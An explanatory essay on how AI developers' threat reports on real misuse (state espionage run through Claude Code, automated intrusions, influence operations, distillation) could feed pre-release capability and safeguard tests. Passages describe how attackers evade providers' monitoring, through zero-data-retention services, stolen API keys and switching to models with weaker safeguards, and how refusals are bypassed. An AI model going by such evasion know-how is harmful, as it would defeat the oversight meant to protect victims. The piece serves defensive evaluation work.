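# How observed misuse of AI feeds into the tests run before a model is released

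## Background: watching for misuse and testing before release

Companies that develop AI models look for people who are using their released models to do harm. Before they release the next model, they test what harm it could help with and how well its defences hold. What investigators learn from real misuse can shape those tests. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published material on both misuse and pre-release testing in September 2026.

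According to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), an espionage group with apparent links to the Russian state built automated workflows on Claude Code, the company's programming agent, and used them to break into accounts and steal data. Investigators counted more than 20 targeted organisations, including ministries, embassies and defence companies, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe.

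Anthropic ran a test on Claude Fable 5.1, then its newest model, that looks like a response to cases of this sort. The results are in the model's *System Card* (2026), the document in which Anthropic reports its pre-release tests. Testers gave the model Claude Code's standard tools and 122 requests. Half of the requests broke Anthropic's usage policy, for example by asking for help with malware. The other half were sensitive but permitted, such as analysing the output of a penetration test (an authorised attempt to break into a system). Over ten runs of each request, the model refused 90.3% of the malicious ones and helped with 98.4% of the rest.

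Nothing in Anthropic's description of the test indicates that the spying led to it. The company had run much the same test on earlier models, and it doesn't say where the 61 malicious requests came from. The resemblance is also fairly loose, because the test consists of separate requests, whereas the spies ran a long operation with many linked steps, known as an attack chain. Elsewhere in the same card, Anthropic does link a test to observed use, though vaguely. It describes the 600 prompts in its election test as "grounded in patterns observed in real usage" but doesn't identify the patterns.

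### Finding misuse of a public model

A threat actor is a person or group that uses, or tries to use, a system to do harm. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page lists several ways a developer can first learn of one: automated detection tools, the company's enforcement team, partners who share intelligence, and open sources, meaning publicly available material. Investigators then review the activity to establish what the actor did and how. They identify who was behind it where the evidence allows, and they ban the accounts. Threat intelligence is the knowledge they build up about who threat actors are, what they want and how they work. Companies and governments publish some of it in threat reports, which describe misuse they have found and usually disrupted.

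Anthropic also says it uses the findings in classifiers (programs that flag or block harmful exchanges), policies and product safeguards, and shares some of them with governments and other partners. Its list does not include pre-release tests. The list comes from a short web page, which is weak evidence of what staff do in practice, and the election prompts suggest that observed usage does inform some tests. Still, the omission makes sense because the urgent job after an incident is to protect the model people are already using, and a finding can help with that without becoming a test for the next model.

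### Testing a model before release

A pre-deployment evaluation is a test run on a model before release. Two main kinds address misuse. A capability evaluation measures what a model can do for an attacker when its safeguards are absent or reduced. A safeguard evaluation measures whether refusals, filters and monitors stop someone trying to misuse the model. In Google DeepMind's approach, capability evaluations show whether a model needs safeguards at all, and red teaming, in which testers play the attacker, shows whether the safeguards are good enough (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*).

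When a model refuses a task, testers can't tell whether it could have done it. Developers therefore run capability evaluations on a helpful-only model, a version without the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests. Anthropic did this when it tested whether Fable 5.1's underlying model could run an influence operation, a covert, coordinated attempt to sway opinion or behaviour under false identities or pretences. In one simulated campaign, the helpful-only version reached a median score of 29.5 out of 32. The fully trained version refused the task, which showed only that its refusal training worked on these prompts.

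What a model can do without its refusals matters because attackers do get past them. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, name several ways: jailbreaks (inputs that defeat a model's safeguards), further training that removes the safeguards, and theft of the model itself. They also explain that a developer may have to build a helpful-only model specially, because developers often train a model to be useful and to refuse harmful requests at the same time, so there may be no earlier version without the refusals.

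Developers can learn more from the two results together than from either alone. If a model has dangerous capabilities but reliably refuses dangerous requests, Bowen and colleagues think its developer might safely offer it through a controlled interface, but that letting people download it would be unsafe. A model that lacks dangerous capabilities but readily agrees to dangerous requests may be safe to release, yet its developer has learned that the same safeguards would fail on a more capable successor. Bowen and colleagues reviewed developers' published reports and found that companies rarely evaluated both versions.

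Neither kind of evaluation can prove that a model is safe. A safeguard evaluation covers only the attacks that testers thought of and had time to try, and a real attacker may put in far more effort. Shah and colleagues propose compensating by giving the red team advantages that an outsider would lack, such as full knowledge of the defences. This helps make up for the difference in effort, but it helps less when testers have chosen the wrong kind of attack.

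### From possible misuse to observed misuse

*The PPOu Framework* (Goldstein and Sastry, 2024) begins with the choice of what to test. Josh Goldstein, then at Georgetown University, and Girish Sastry, then at OpenAI, wanted a way to judge how likely someone is to use a given AI system for a given malicious purpose. Their framework has three stages, which give it its name: plausibility, performance and observed use.

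In Stage 0, which comes before any of these, researchers decide which misuses to study. X is usually obvious because it is the system a company is about to release, but the possible misuses, Y, are almost endless. Researchers can ask experts in various fields, study past misuse of earlier or related systems, work through existing taxonomies of risk, look at what worries policymakers, or model where a high-risk system is vulnerable. Any misuse they miss here will also be missing from the later stages. Goldstein and Sastry imagine an AI system that synthesises voices and intrudes on air traffic radio. If nobody asks whether that could happen, nobody will red-team for it or check whether pilots would be fooled.

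At the plausibility stage, testers try to establish whether a model can perform a harmful task at all, even once. They usually do this by red teaming. They need not produce the full harm, because success at something close to it can be enough. For example, a system that designs novel harmless chemicals might plausibly design harmful ones. Testers have to judge how close is close enough. Goldstein and Sastry suggest a safety margin, so that a near miss counts as plausible if further training could close the gap. Negative results are hard to interpret because testers see the same failure whether the model lacks an ability or nobody found the prompt or supplied the tool that would have brought it out. Goldstein and Sastry call this the capability elicitation problem.

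Performance is how reliably, cheaply and easily a model can carry out a harmful task, and how much uplift it provides. Uplift is how much more an attacker can achieve with the model than with other available means. Leaving it out can badly distort a finding. Goldstein and Sastry recount a 2023 exercise by Soice and colleagues in which students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology got a chatbot to suggest four potential pandemic pathogens. The result drew attention from policymakers and the press, but the exercise had not compared the chatbot with an ordinary search engine. Later studies that did measure uplift had less clear-cut results.

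Some performance experiments come close to real conditions. In one, which Goldstein and Sastry also describe, Kreps and Kriner sent letters to 7,132 US state legislators, some written by people and some by a language model. Offices answered the machine-written letters only a few per cent less often than the others, which suggests that someone could use a model to fake public sentiment. However, to learn how a Russian propaganda organisation would use a new system, researchers would have to give that organisation access to it.

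Observed use fills that gap by showing what people actually do. If a company controls access to its model, its staff can monitor how customers use it, though this means some loss of privacy. If anyone can download the model, the company mostly can't monitor its use, and the evidence has to come from investigators working with public material, journalists who interview the people involved, criminal forums and leaked chat logs. Incident databases can then make it easier to compare separate cases.

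Evidence from observed misuse also has weaknesses. Much misuse goes undetected, and if the undetected cases differ systematically from the known ones, conclusions drawn from the known ones will be biased by this selection effect. Threat actors may also adopt a technology they once ignored, or find that a newer model can do what an older one could not.

Goldstein and Sastry present the stages in sequence but say that real work is less orderly. When researchers observe a use that nobody had thought of, they return to Stage 0 and add it as a new Y. They can then test whether the next system could do it and how well. Observed use can also lead to new red teaming of the system already on the market, or help researchers build better benchmarks for the performance stage. The return to Stage 0 matters most for pre-deployment evaluation because it can add misuses that testers never imagined to their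 list.

### What a single case can teach

To learn from a case of misuse, Goldstein and Sastry ask what exactly the application was, who the actor was, and how frequently this happens. In their hypothetical example, researchers fear that terrorist groups will use a language model to devise dangerous chemical mixtures, so they have tested for plausibility and performance.

Suppose that terrorists do use the model, but for help with logistics, such as the timing and location of an attack and how members of the group should communicate. The researchers predicted the actor correctly but not the application. Even excellent chemistry tests could miss this misuse, because planning an attack calls on different abilities, and much of it looks like ordinary planning. Or suppose that the chemistry questions do come, but from a state with little expertise in the subject. In that case the researchers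 had the wrong actor, and the remedy might include diplomatic pressure, which would hardly work on a terrorist cell. Frequency also matters, because one terrorist asking one question poses a very different risk from dozens of groups asking routinely and following up in ways that suggest they are acting offline.

The Claude Code case leaves some of the same questions open for a tester. The application, automated espionage across a whole operation, is clear enough, and Anthropic gives reasons for attributing it to a particular actor. But Anthropic says it chose its published cases because they were notable and novel, so they cannot show how common such operations are.

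Expectations about misuse go wrong partly because of a bias that Goldstein and Sastry call mirroring, the assumption that adversaries will misuse a system as the analysts themselves would. A chemist, for example, will tend to think of chemical attacks. Expectations also go wrong because a model may turn out to have abilities that nobody knew of at release. OpenAI's researchers had already warned in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), which introduced the language model GPT-3, that misuse is hard to anticipate because it often means repurposing a model for ends, or in settings, that its makers never intended.

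Goldstein and Sastry give an example from the 1980s, when US government analysts worried that if the source code for encryption became public, the Soviet Union would use it to break into American networks. That did not happen. Instead, criminals used encryption to hide their activities, including the exchange of child sexual abuse material. The analysts were wrong about both who would misuse encryption and how, so testing more carefully for the break-ins they feared would not have helped them.

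Testers still have to imagine misuse that nobody has observed. Shah and colleagues limit their work to harms severe enough to damage humanity as a whole, and argue that it is too dangerous to wait for one to happen before deciding what to do. The case for learning from observed misuse is much stronger where the harm is frequent and survivable, as with most fraud.

### How a case becomes a test

In outline, the feedback process has six stages: detect, record, select, build a scenario, run, and revise. After someone notices the misuse, investigators record it, and how useful the record is later depends on the detail they keep. A note that an account broke the rules on hacking is enough to justify a ban, but a tester needs to know what the actor was after, which tools they had, and which steps were done by the model and which by a person.

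Goldstein and Sastry call this selection step Stage 0. Testers have limited time, so they have to weigh a case's severity and frequency against harms that nobody has yet seen. If they choose a case, they turn it into a scenario, a test task that gives a model or a human tester an attacker's goal, setting and tools. In Anthropic's influence-operation test, the model can open accounts and post in a simulated social media environment, with bans and rate limits inspired by those on real platforms. Such scenarios always simplify. Claude plays the targets in Anthropic's simulation, so a high score shows that the model can run a campaign, but not whether real people would believe it.

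Testers then run the scenario, using a helpful-only model to measure capability and the version with safeguards to check whether those safeguards hold. They have to keep revising the scenario afterwards, partly because attackers change their methods. Because of the lag between the first real occurrence of a kind of misuse and the first model release tested against it, a new model may be tested against outdated attacks. Tests can also become too easy as models improve. Anthropic judged that its influence-operation test appeared to have reached saturation, the point at which scores are so high that a test no longer distinguishes between models or sets an upper bound on their ability. It classed the result as inconclusive and began developing a more realistic replacement.

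## What the published threat reports show

Three companies publish threat reports regularly enough for outsiders to follow how misuse changes. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, began in February 2024. Google Threat Intelligence Group, a team that tracks criminal and state-backed hackers, published its first report on the misuse of generative AI in January 2025, and Anthropic followed that March. The companies work from different evidence, which affects what a tester can learn from each company's reports.

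### Where the evidence comes from

OpenAI's investigators start with accounts on the company's own service, where they can see users' requests and uploaded documents, and then look for the results elsewhere online. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two clusters of accounts that probably originated in China. Operators in one cluster generated comments and images that blamed data centres for higher electricity bills. The investigators found this material on X, posted by accounts that appeared to be fake. The operators had also asked ChatGPT to edit their work reports. From these reports, the investigators learned how the team hoped to build credible false identities and stop platforms from removing them, which they could only have guessed from the posts on X.

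A typical OpenAI case study describes the actor, the behaviour and the impact. The company rates the impact of influence operations on the Breakout Scale, which runs from 1 to 6 and measures how far a campaign has spread beyond its own accounts. None of the five operations in OpenAI's *Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations*, from May 2024, scored above 2.

From October 2024, OpenAI published a report every four months that collected many cases. The June 2025 edition, *Disrupting malicious uses of AI*, contained ten, and the February 2026 edition, *Disrupting malicious uses of our models*, contained eight. Since then, its reports have been narrower and, recently, more frequent. OpenAI reported the two Chinese clusters in June, a scam operation in Cambodia in early August (covered in TechRadar's *OpenAI says it stopped an Asian scam campaign hijacking ChatGPT*), and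 a single Russian campaign later that month.

That last report, OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026), is useful to testers because it has separate sections for what the operators did with AI and what they did without it. They used ChatGPT mainly to write social media posts promoting a supposed institute of experts in Israel. The institute's website was the core of the operation, and OpenAI's models had not generated the articles on it. Investigators checked 36 of the articles and found that 34 were copies of work published elsewhere. A test of whether a model can write promotional posts would therefore cover only a small part of this campaign.

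OpenAI's newest report, dated 8 October 2026, covers one Russian and one Iranian operation. The Russian operators secretly controlled a research centre in Latin America, whose local employees apparently did honest research without knowing who they worked for (Antoniuk, *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, 2026).

Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), whose newest edition appeared on 16 November, covers misuse of other companies' tools as well as Google's own model, Gemini. Google also owns Mandiant, which investigates break-ins for the victims, so Google's analysts may learn of an attack from the damage or from the attackers' servers, without having seen any prompts.

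Google's analysts mostly describe trends in their reports and illustrate them with what particular groups did, rather than writing long case studies. In the September 2026 edition, for example, they described a Chinese-linked group that used language models to study targets, write deceptive messages, develop malware and fix problems after breaking in, according to SecurityWeek's *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns* (2026). They also described an Iranian-backed group using AI for research and translation, and a North Korean one using it to help steal cryptocurrency. Google published its second report in November 2025, ten months after the first. More editions followed in February, May, September and November 2026, so the series is now roughly quarterly.

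Like OpenAI, Anthropic works mainly from activity on its own accounts, but its cyber case studies are longer and more technical than OpenAI's. It published collections of cases in March and August 2025, a report on one espionage campaign that November, and its newest collection in September 2026. Anthropic labels each cyber actor with a number and the letters GTG, for "Generative Threat Group". A case study may list the targets, describe how the actor used AI at each stage, and give technical traces that other defenders can search for. Investigators also try to judge uplift by asking how much AI increased the operation's speed, scale and depth. The September 2026 collection covers cases that Anthropic disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Besides hacking, influence operations and fraud, they include surveillance, biological misuse, conventional weapons development and distillation,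 which means training one model on another's outputs to copy its abilities.

Prompts are very useful for turning a case into a test because they show what the actor wanted from the model, and the replies show which requests it complied with. But a company can lose sight of an operator who switches to a competitor's model. OpenAI has found operators doing this, and the summary of its *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that threat actors may use different models at different points in their work. Incident responders, by contrast, can often establish what happened to the victim but may have to infer which parts of the operation a model carried out.

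### From help with old methods to automated attacks

In the October 2025 edition of *Disrupting malicious uses of AI*, OpenAI judged that threat actors were mostly fitting AI into the ways they already worked. One case, which it later republished as *Cyber Operation* (2025), involved accounts whose activity overlapped with that of hacking groups already known to security companies. The operators used ChatGPT to help with phishing (deceptive messages that trick people into giving up access) and writing scripts, which are standard hacking tasks that a model makes quicker.

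Google had reached a similar view in January 2025, when its analysts found that attackers were using AI mostly to be more productive. By November they thought this had started to change. In that month's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025), Google reported malware that queried a language model while running and changed its behaviour in response. The model supplied some of the malware's instructions during the attack, instead of the author writing them all in advance as usual. A developer checking for misuse might therefore see only short requests from a program, with no conversation to reveal their purpose.

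In *Recent advances in how threat actors use AI tools*, Sandra Joyce, who heads Google Threat Intelligence, called this a new phase, although she also described the attackers as experimenting. Most misuse did not change suddenly. The February 2026 edition of Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker*, which covers the last three months of 2025, again reported that AI made attackers more productive at researching targets, deceiving people and developing malware.

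In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed a more ambitious operation, which it had first detected in mid-September. The company named the actor GTG-1002 and suspected that a state was behind it. The group broke into government and critical infrastructure targets in several countries (Guru, Moix and Klein of Anthropic, *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, 2026). It connected Claude Code to freely available security tools and built scaffolding, the software that lets a model use tools and carry on from one step to the next. Claude ran commands itself, examined the results, and decided what to do next and which data to collect. It carried out much of the attack this way, from studying the targets to taking their data.

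GTG-1002's way of working was unusual at first, but by September 2026 Anthropic had found it among every class of actor it investigated, from state services to individuals. This is partly because anyone can now download software that does much of what GTG-1002's scaffolding did. In most of the cyber operations Anthropic described that month, AI carried out attacks directly or coordinated them, while people chose the targets and reviewed what the AI had stolen.

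Some of these operations were very fast. Anthropic investigated several apparent affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal group that steals data and threatens to publish it unless the victim pays. In one case, the attackers went from a single stolen credential to full administrative control of the victim's cloud systems in about three hours. In another, they took login tokens belonging to more than 40 organisations in about 34 hours, and AI agents did nearly all the work.

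The actors in the September cases used Claude Haiku, Sonnet and Opus. Anthropic found no misuse of its more powerful Fable or Mythos-class models except in one case of distillation. The September cases are therefore evidence of what attackers could do with models weaker than those Anthropic was testing by then.

Google's reports changed in much the same direction during 2026. In May, Google announced the first zero-day exploit that it believed an attacker had developed with AI. A zero-day exploit uses a software flaw that the software's maker doesn't yet know about. The attacker had planned to use it widely, but Google found it first and thinks that doing so may have prevented the attack. Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), published in September, has the subtitle *From Prompting to Autonomy*. It describes a case, also covered by SecurityWeek, in which a criminal group used an AI coding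 chatbot to plan, build and carry out a mass theft of login credentials in less than six hours.

Google's strongest claim, in the November edition, was that an intrusion had been carried out with no person involved at any stage, which it believed was a first. *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) describes the system used, which the analysts named "exploit_agent". It watched for updates to widely used software, worked out what flaw each update fixed, and wrote and launched an attack on that flaw. Data on a server used in the operation suggested that French media, entertainment and education websites were targets.

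"Fully automated" applies only to the sequence from finding a flaw to breaking in. Someone had to set the system up, and Otto mentions a configuration file with comments in Russian on where to enter the keys that give access to AI models. Even so, the automation is a major change from the attacks Google had described before, in which people directed the work and AI sped it up. The tools also left obvious traces.

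More automation doesn't always mean more successful attacks. On 21 October 2026, developers fixed two flaws in PHP, a programming language that many websites run on. Hundreds of supposed exploits appeared within days. Google thought that many were AI-generated, and most of them didn't work. But Google also found that attackers exploited 22 flaws unknown to the software's maker in August 2026, up from an average of eight a month in 2025. The count doesn't show how many of these flaws AI helped to find.

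Simple assistance was still common in OpenAI's latest reports, so the appearance of automation in later reports does not show that misuse in general has shifted to it. The first appearance of a method is weak evidence of how many people use it. OpenAI rated the Russian operation in Latin America as Category 5 on the Breakout Scale, the highest level of any operation it had disrupted, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). Yet the operators had mainly used ChatGPT to write reports to their superior.

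### A year of banned accounts

Counting methods across many accounts shows what is common better than a few striking cases can. Guru and colleagues counted the methods of people who used Claude in malicious cyber activity. They studied 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned between March 2025 and March 2026 for breaking its usage policy's rules on hacking. These were only some of the accounts it banned in that period, chosen because the researchers had enough detail about what each user had done.

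For each account, they summarized the activity and extracted the methods it involved. They then matched these methods to MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of the tactics and techniques seen in real cyberattacks. A tactic is something an attacker wants to achieve at some point in an attack, such as avoiding detection, and a technique is a way of achieving it. This produced 13,873 observations of 482 different techniques, covering all 14 of the catalogue's tactics. Verizon, the telecommunications company, included some of the results in its 2026 report on data breaches.

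Most users wanted help with preparing an attack or hiding it. Far fewer used Claude for work inside a network they had already entered.

| What the user did with Claude's help | Share of the 832 accounts |
|---|---|
| Avoided defences, by any technique | 84.4% |
| Developed tools or other capabilities, usually malware | 69% |
| Disguised files or information | 64.7% |
| Collected data from a compromised computer | 55.9% |
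| Disabled or weakened defences | 54.9% |
| Gained higher privileges or caused the final damage | 22.5% |
| Moved from one machine to others in a network | 6.5% |

Malware development appeared in 560 accounts, but only 54 people used Claude for lateral movement, the last row of the table. Guru and colleagues also found relatively few attacks on cloud infrastructure and on the systems that manage users across a company's network, though both are common in real hacking. A model could still be useful for these tasks despite the low counts. Attackers may already have had good tools for them, or the model may have refused to help more often.

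The researchers also gave each user a score from 0 to 100, called the AI Risk Enablement Score (ARiES), to identify the most worrying users. It combines the user's threat profile, how much the model contributed to the harm the user asked for, and the impact, whether or not it has happened yet.

They add these components together, which is a departure from the traditional formula for cyber risk:

risk = threat × vulnerability × impact

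Multiplying the components gives a score of zero if any of them is zero. This is reasonable for predicting whether an attack will succeed, because an attack missing an essential part will fail, but it works badly for deciding whom to investigate. Suppose someone uses Claude to write working malware, but Anthropic has no evidence that they have attacked anybody. If the three components were, for illustration, 0.8, 0.9 and 0, adding them would give 1.7, but multiplying them would give 0 and hide a person whom investigators would very much want to find. Adding also catches inexperienced users with no clear malicious intent who end up with a dangerous exploit while experimenting. The drawback of adding is that the score measures how concerning the misuse is, not how likely an attack is to work.

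The average user scored 46.8 on this scale. The 54 who used Claude for lateral movement averaged 56.4, and no other technique distinguished high-risk users as clearly. Some of that relationship may come from the scoring itself, since the researchers say lateral movement is among the most heavily weighted activities. Still, it is reasonable to worry more about someone directing a model inside a victim's network than about someone asking it for malware.

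Several things analysts traditionally look at turned out to be poor guides. An actor's technical skill had a correlation of only 0.28 with the rest of the score, accounting for about 8% of the variation. The correlation for the number of techniques an actor used was similar, at 0.27. Whether people used the chat interface, Claude Code or direct access for programmers also made little difference. About 80% of them had misused Claude Code, so using an agent was normal and no longer a sign of a particularly serious attacker.

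GTG-1002 is the clearest example of why counting techniques isn't enough. It had the maximum score of 100 but used only 30 techniques. The median user in the study used 16, and several users whom the researchers rated as low risk used more than 30. GTG-1002 stood out because of how it got the model to link the techniques together and make decisions along the way, which the MITRE catalogue had no entry for. A tester who checked a model separately on each of the study's most common techniques could miss the most dangerous thing any of these actors did.

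The share of actors scored as medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first six months to 56% in the second. The typical number of techniques stayed at 16, and the most common ones stayed much the same, but there was a modest shift towards work inside networks. Guru and colleagues report that tool development fell by 12% and phishing by 8.6%, while searching a compromised system for user accounts rose by 8.9% and automated data theft by 6.2%.

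The researchers acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the increase in risk. If investigators become better at finding serious attackers, the average banned account will look more serious even if attackers in general haven't changed. Claude's improvement during the year is another possible explanation, which they don't discuss. The score includes the model's contribution, so the same person making the same request might have scored higher at the end of the year. The shift towards work inside networks is some evidence that behaviour did change, but I would not treat 33% and 56% as estimates for attackers as a whole. The researchers also conclude that the total number of attackers is growing, which a sample selected for its detail can't show.

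In Anthropic's September cases, agents often worked through entire networks, but only about one in fifteen of the 832 accounts in the study used Claude for lateral movement. The two sets of evidence overlap only partly in time, and Anthropic picked the September cases for their novelty. A tester can reasonably use the study to judge what ordinary misuse looks like and the case reports to judge how severe it can be.

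### What the companies did with their findings

All three companies say they act on what they find. They ban the accounts and often pass information to authorities or other companies. They say much less about whether a case ever changes the tests for the next model.

OpenAI is the least specific. It wrote in its June 2025 report that every operation it disrupts helps it to "refine our defenses". That could include better tests, but it could equally mean better monitoring of ChatGPT. In its reports on the Chinese clusters and the supposed Israeli institute, the company describes bans and explains what other people can learn from the cases, but doesn't mention testing models. The omission is weak evidence about what happens inside OpenAI, because the company writes these reports largely to help governments, other companies and the public recognise similar operations, and these readers have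 little need to know how it evaluates its models.

Google gives a little more detail. In February 2026, Google (2026) said that it had strengthened its security controls and the Gemini models against misuse. In May it listed classifiers, protections inside the model and account bans as safeguards. SecurityWeek reports that Google has also introduced defences against distillation, which make Gemini's answers less useful to someone trying to copy the model. A developer that changes a model to resist misuse would normally want to check that the change worked, so these findings probably lead to some testing. This is an inference, and it doesn't show whether the tests use the cases that Google's analysts found.

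The National CIO Review's *AI Agents Are Taking Over More of the Cyberattack Workflow* also refers directly to testing, listing "security testing" among Google's responses to the misuse it described in September 2026. The phrase could refer to tests of a new Gemini model before release or to tests of products that Google's customers already use.

Anthropic has published the most about what it changed. Its *Threat Intelligence* page gives a general list, while Guru and colleagues describe specific changes that followed their study. Anthropic updated its classifiers to catch the highest-risk actors and extended its probes, which look for signs of misuse in a model's internal activity. It is also developing ways to detect a model carrying out many steps of an attack on its own, which the MITRE catalogue doesn't cover well. These changes closely match the study's findings, which is good evidence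 that the study affected the company's defences.

Guru and colleagues also report that Anthropic now blocks some requests to its most capable models as they arrive, including requests to develop ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays. Anthropic has a verification programme so that legitimate security workers can continue activities that are useful to both attackers and defenders. The researchers are also talking to MITRE about adding the missing kinds of behaviour to its catalogue. If MITRE does so, testers at other companies could use the new categories without access to Anthropic's records.

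Only one item on Guru and colleagues' list involves studying a model before its general release. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic examines what its most capable model can do in a cyberattack before releasing it to the wider public, so that it can design safeguards in time. Guru and colleagues include the project in their account of how the findings inform Anthropic's safeguards, and this is the closest these reports come to linking recorded misuse to a pre-deployment evaluation. But they describe the project as a way to learn where AI capabilities are heading before attackers can use them. They don't identify any test in it that came from the 832 accounts or from GTG-1002.

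## Which misuse goes unrecorded

Testers who work from published cases see only the misuse that has passed several filters. The actor has to use a monitored service. Someone then has to notice the activity, decide to investigate it and learn enough to understand it. Finally, the company has to consider the case worth publishing. A company's own testers can avoid this last filter by asking colleagues for unpublished cases, but the earlier filters still limit what they see. Some kinds of misuse pass the filters much more easily than others, which produces the selection effect that Goldstein and Sastry warn about.

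### Where cases drop out

Some customers have zero data retention, which means the provider doesn't store what they send and so can't investigate it later. Anthropic describes an unauthorised platform that gave dozens of life scientists access to Claude from countries where Anthropic doesn't offer it, and that used a service with zero data retention to hide its traffic. Anthropic found the platform in May 2026, after a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application for research that could make the chikungunya virus more dangerous. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator was back within days, and the platform's users kept reaching Claude through partners with zero data retention.

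Stolen credentials can also hide who is misusing a model. One hacker who attacked European political parties worked for a month using only stolen API keys, codes that let a program use a paying customer's account. The hacker's traffic therefore seemed to come from those customers.

Even when a company can read the conversations, misuse may look harmless. A Chinese app studio used Claude to play more than 4,700 invented people on dating apps, who talked with at least 25,000 users in two weeks. The studio told those users that everyone on the apps was human. Its instructions to Claude read like those of an ordinary role-play service, and Anthropic says neither the deception nor the way the studio made money was visible in any exchange. OpenAI describes a "gray zone" of requests, such as translating a text or modifying code, that could be innocent or abusive depending on the context. Its investigators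 therefore look for patterns in an actor's behaviour, but a pattern takes time to emerge and a careful actor can avoid making one.

Careless actors are easier to catch. Staff of three Iranian propaganda institutions hid their location from Anthropic, then repeatedly named their employers and their own roles in conversation with Claude. Discussing biological misuse, Anthropic says that openly stated malicious intent often signals an unsophisticated actor, because more skilled ones present their work as legitimate research. A tester who copies recorded requests may therefore include too many blatant ones, which are also the easiest for a model to refuse.

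An investigation can depend on a tip from an outsider. Anthropic found a Russian operation in the Central African Republic after a tip from a research group that follows the Wagner mercenary network, and a Kenyan one after a tip from OpenAI. It would have been less likely to find a similar operation in a country that no such group watches.

Investigators may still learn too little to be sure what happened. OpenAI banned accounts behind a romance scam, probably run from Cambodia, that seemed to be defrauding hundreds of Indonesian men a month. Its main evidence was what the scammers had typed into ChatGPT, including their estimates of what each victim would pay, and it couldn't check those claims. A tester could reconstruct the scammers' requests from such a case but wouldn't know which requests brought in the money.

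Companies don't publish most routine cases. When a company picks cases for their novelty, as Anthropic did in September 2026, it reports the first use of a method but not the fiftieth, even though the fiftieth is good evidence that the method is common. Anthropic also withheld the countries, institutions, biological agents and techniques in its biology cases, which is sensible but leaves outside testers little to build tests from. As far as Anthropic knows, no company had previously published evidence that people might be misusing its platform to develop biological weapons, so an outsider estimating this kind of misuse from companies' published cases would have put it at zero until then.

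### Work spread over several companies

When an actor uses several companies' models, each company has only part of the evidence. Ben Nimmo, who leads investigations at OpenAI, told reporters in October 2025 that this gives investigators "just a glimpse" of how an actor uses any one model (Axios, *Foreign adversaries are using multiple AI tools to power hacks*, 2025). A Russian influence operation, for instance, had used ChatGPT to write prompts that seemed intended for another company's video model. Another group used ChatGPT for help with phishing and asked what tasks it could automate with the Chinese model DeepSeek. OpenAI couldn't tell whether the group then used DeepSeek that way.

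The dating-app studio divided its work more neatly among three models. Claude held the conversations, another company's model suggested replies for the real people the studio had hired to make the apps convincing, and an image model produced the profile pictures. Each company could have recorded its own part accurately and written a fair test of it, but nobody would have tested what the parts could do together.

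Good safeguards can also keep misuse out of a company's records by driving it elsewhere. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) found in *AI Security Leaderboard* that safeguards differ so much between companies that an actor refused by one model could look for another that complies. Anthropic saw this with the Chinese developer Zhipu, which was trying to copy the hacking abilities of leading American models. Zhipu's employees gave up on Claude Fable and moved to an older Claude model and a competitor's best model, because they judged the safeguards on those to be weaker. A well-defended model's clean record is therefore only partly evidence that its defences work, since it also reflects misuse that has moved elsewhere.

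When evidence is split between companies, the combined record can overcount misuse as well as undercount it. OpenAI found that an influence operation Anthropic exposed in 2025 was linked to an actor OpenAI had banned the year before. It could make the connection only because Anthropic had published enough detail. Without that detail, someone adding up the two companies' cases would have counted one actor as two.

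### Models that nobody monitors

When people run an open-weight model, one that anyone can download, on their own computers, the developer never sees their prompts. Companies usually learn about misuse of these models only when the person also uses a monitored service.

In Mali, a consultant used Claude to build a surveillance system for the state intelligence service. The system covers about 25 million SIM cards and can write a dossier on the owner of any phone number. It uses models that run on the service's own premises, so Anthropic could stop the consultant's programming by banning the account but could not affect the finished system. If the consultant had also used a local model for the programming, Anthropic would have had no record of the case.

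OpenAI had a similarly partial view of a much larger organisation. In October 2025 a user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign to discredit Sanae Takaichi, who soon became Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused. A couple of weeks later the same user asked it to polish a status report on what was clearly the same campaign, which had gone ahead without ChatGPT's help. Other reports from this user described hundreds of staff, thousands of fake accounts and the use of DeepSeek and Qwen, two Chinese open-weight models, on local machines. The posts OpenAI could find online didn't appear to come from its own models. If the user had not come back, OpenAI's records would have shown one refused request and no sign that the campaign had gone ahead.

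*Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, OpenAI's October 2026 report on Russian and Iranian operators, discusses internal reporting by both groups. OpenAI learned of this because somebody wanted help with the paperwork. An organisation whose staff write reports for their managers is more likely to leave this sort of trace than a criminal working alone.

Without such luck, investigators have to rely on evidence from outside the AI companies, and each source has a bias of its own:

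- **Seized devices.** Anthropic notes that governments, United Nations panels and other investigators have traditionally uncovered weapons work from recovered hardware and public sources. A seized computer may hold both the model and what its owner asked. But police can seize devices only from people they can identify and reach, often long after the event.
- **Criminal forums and leaked chats.** Sellers on forums have reason to exaggerate what their tools can do, and people who keep quiet don't appear at all.
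- **Malware analysis.** Analysts can recognise malware that contacts a language model while it runs, like the examples Google reported in 2025. If a model only helped to write the code, the finished program may contain no sign of it. Most scams and influence operations leave no malware to analyse.
- **Victim reports.** The FBI has warned the public about a scam in which fake lawyers offer to recover money that people have already lost to fraud. OpenAI later described how scammers used ChatGPT to write the lawyers' messages. Victims can report what they lost, but they can seldom tell whether a model wrote to them, and some are too embarrassed to report anything.

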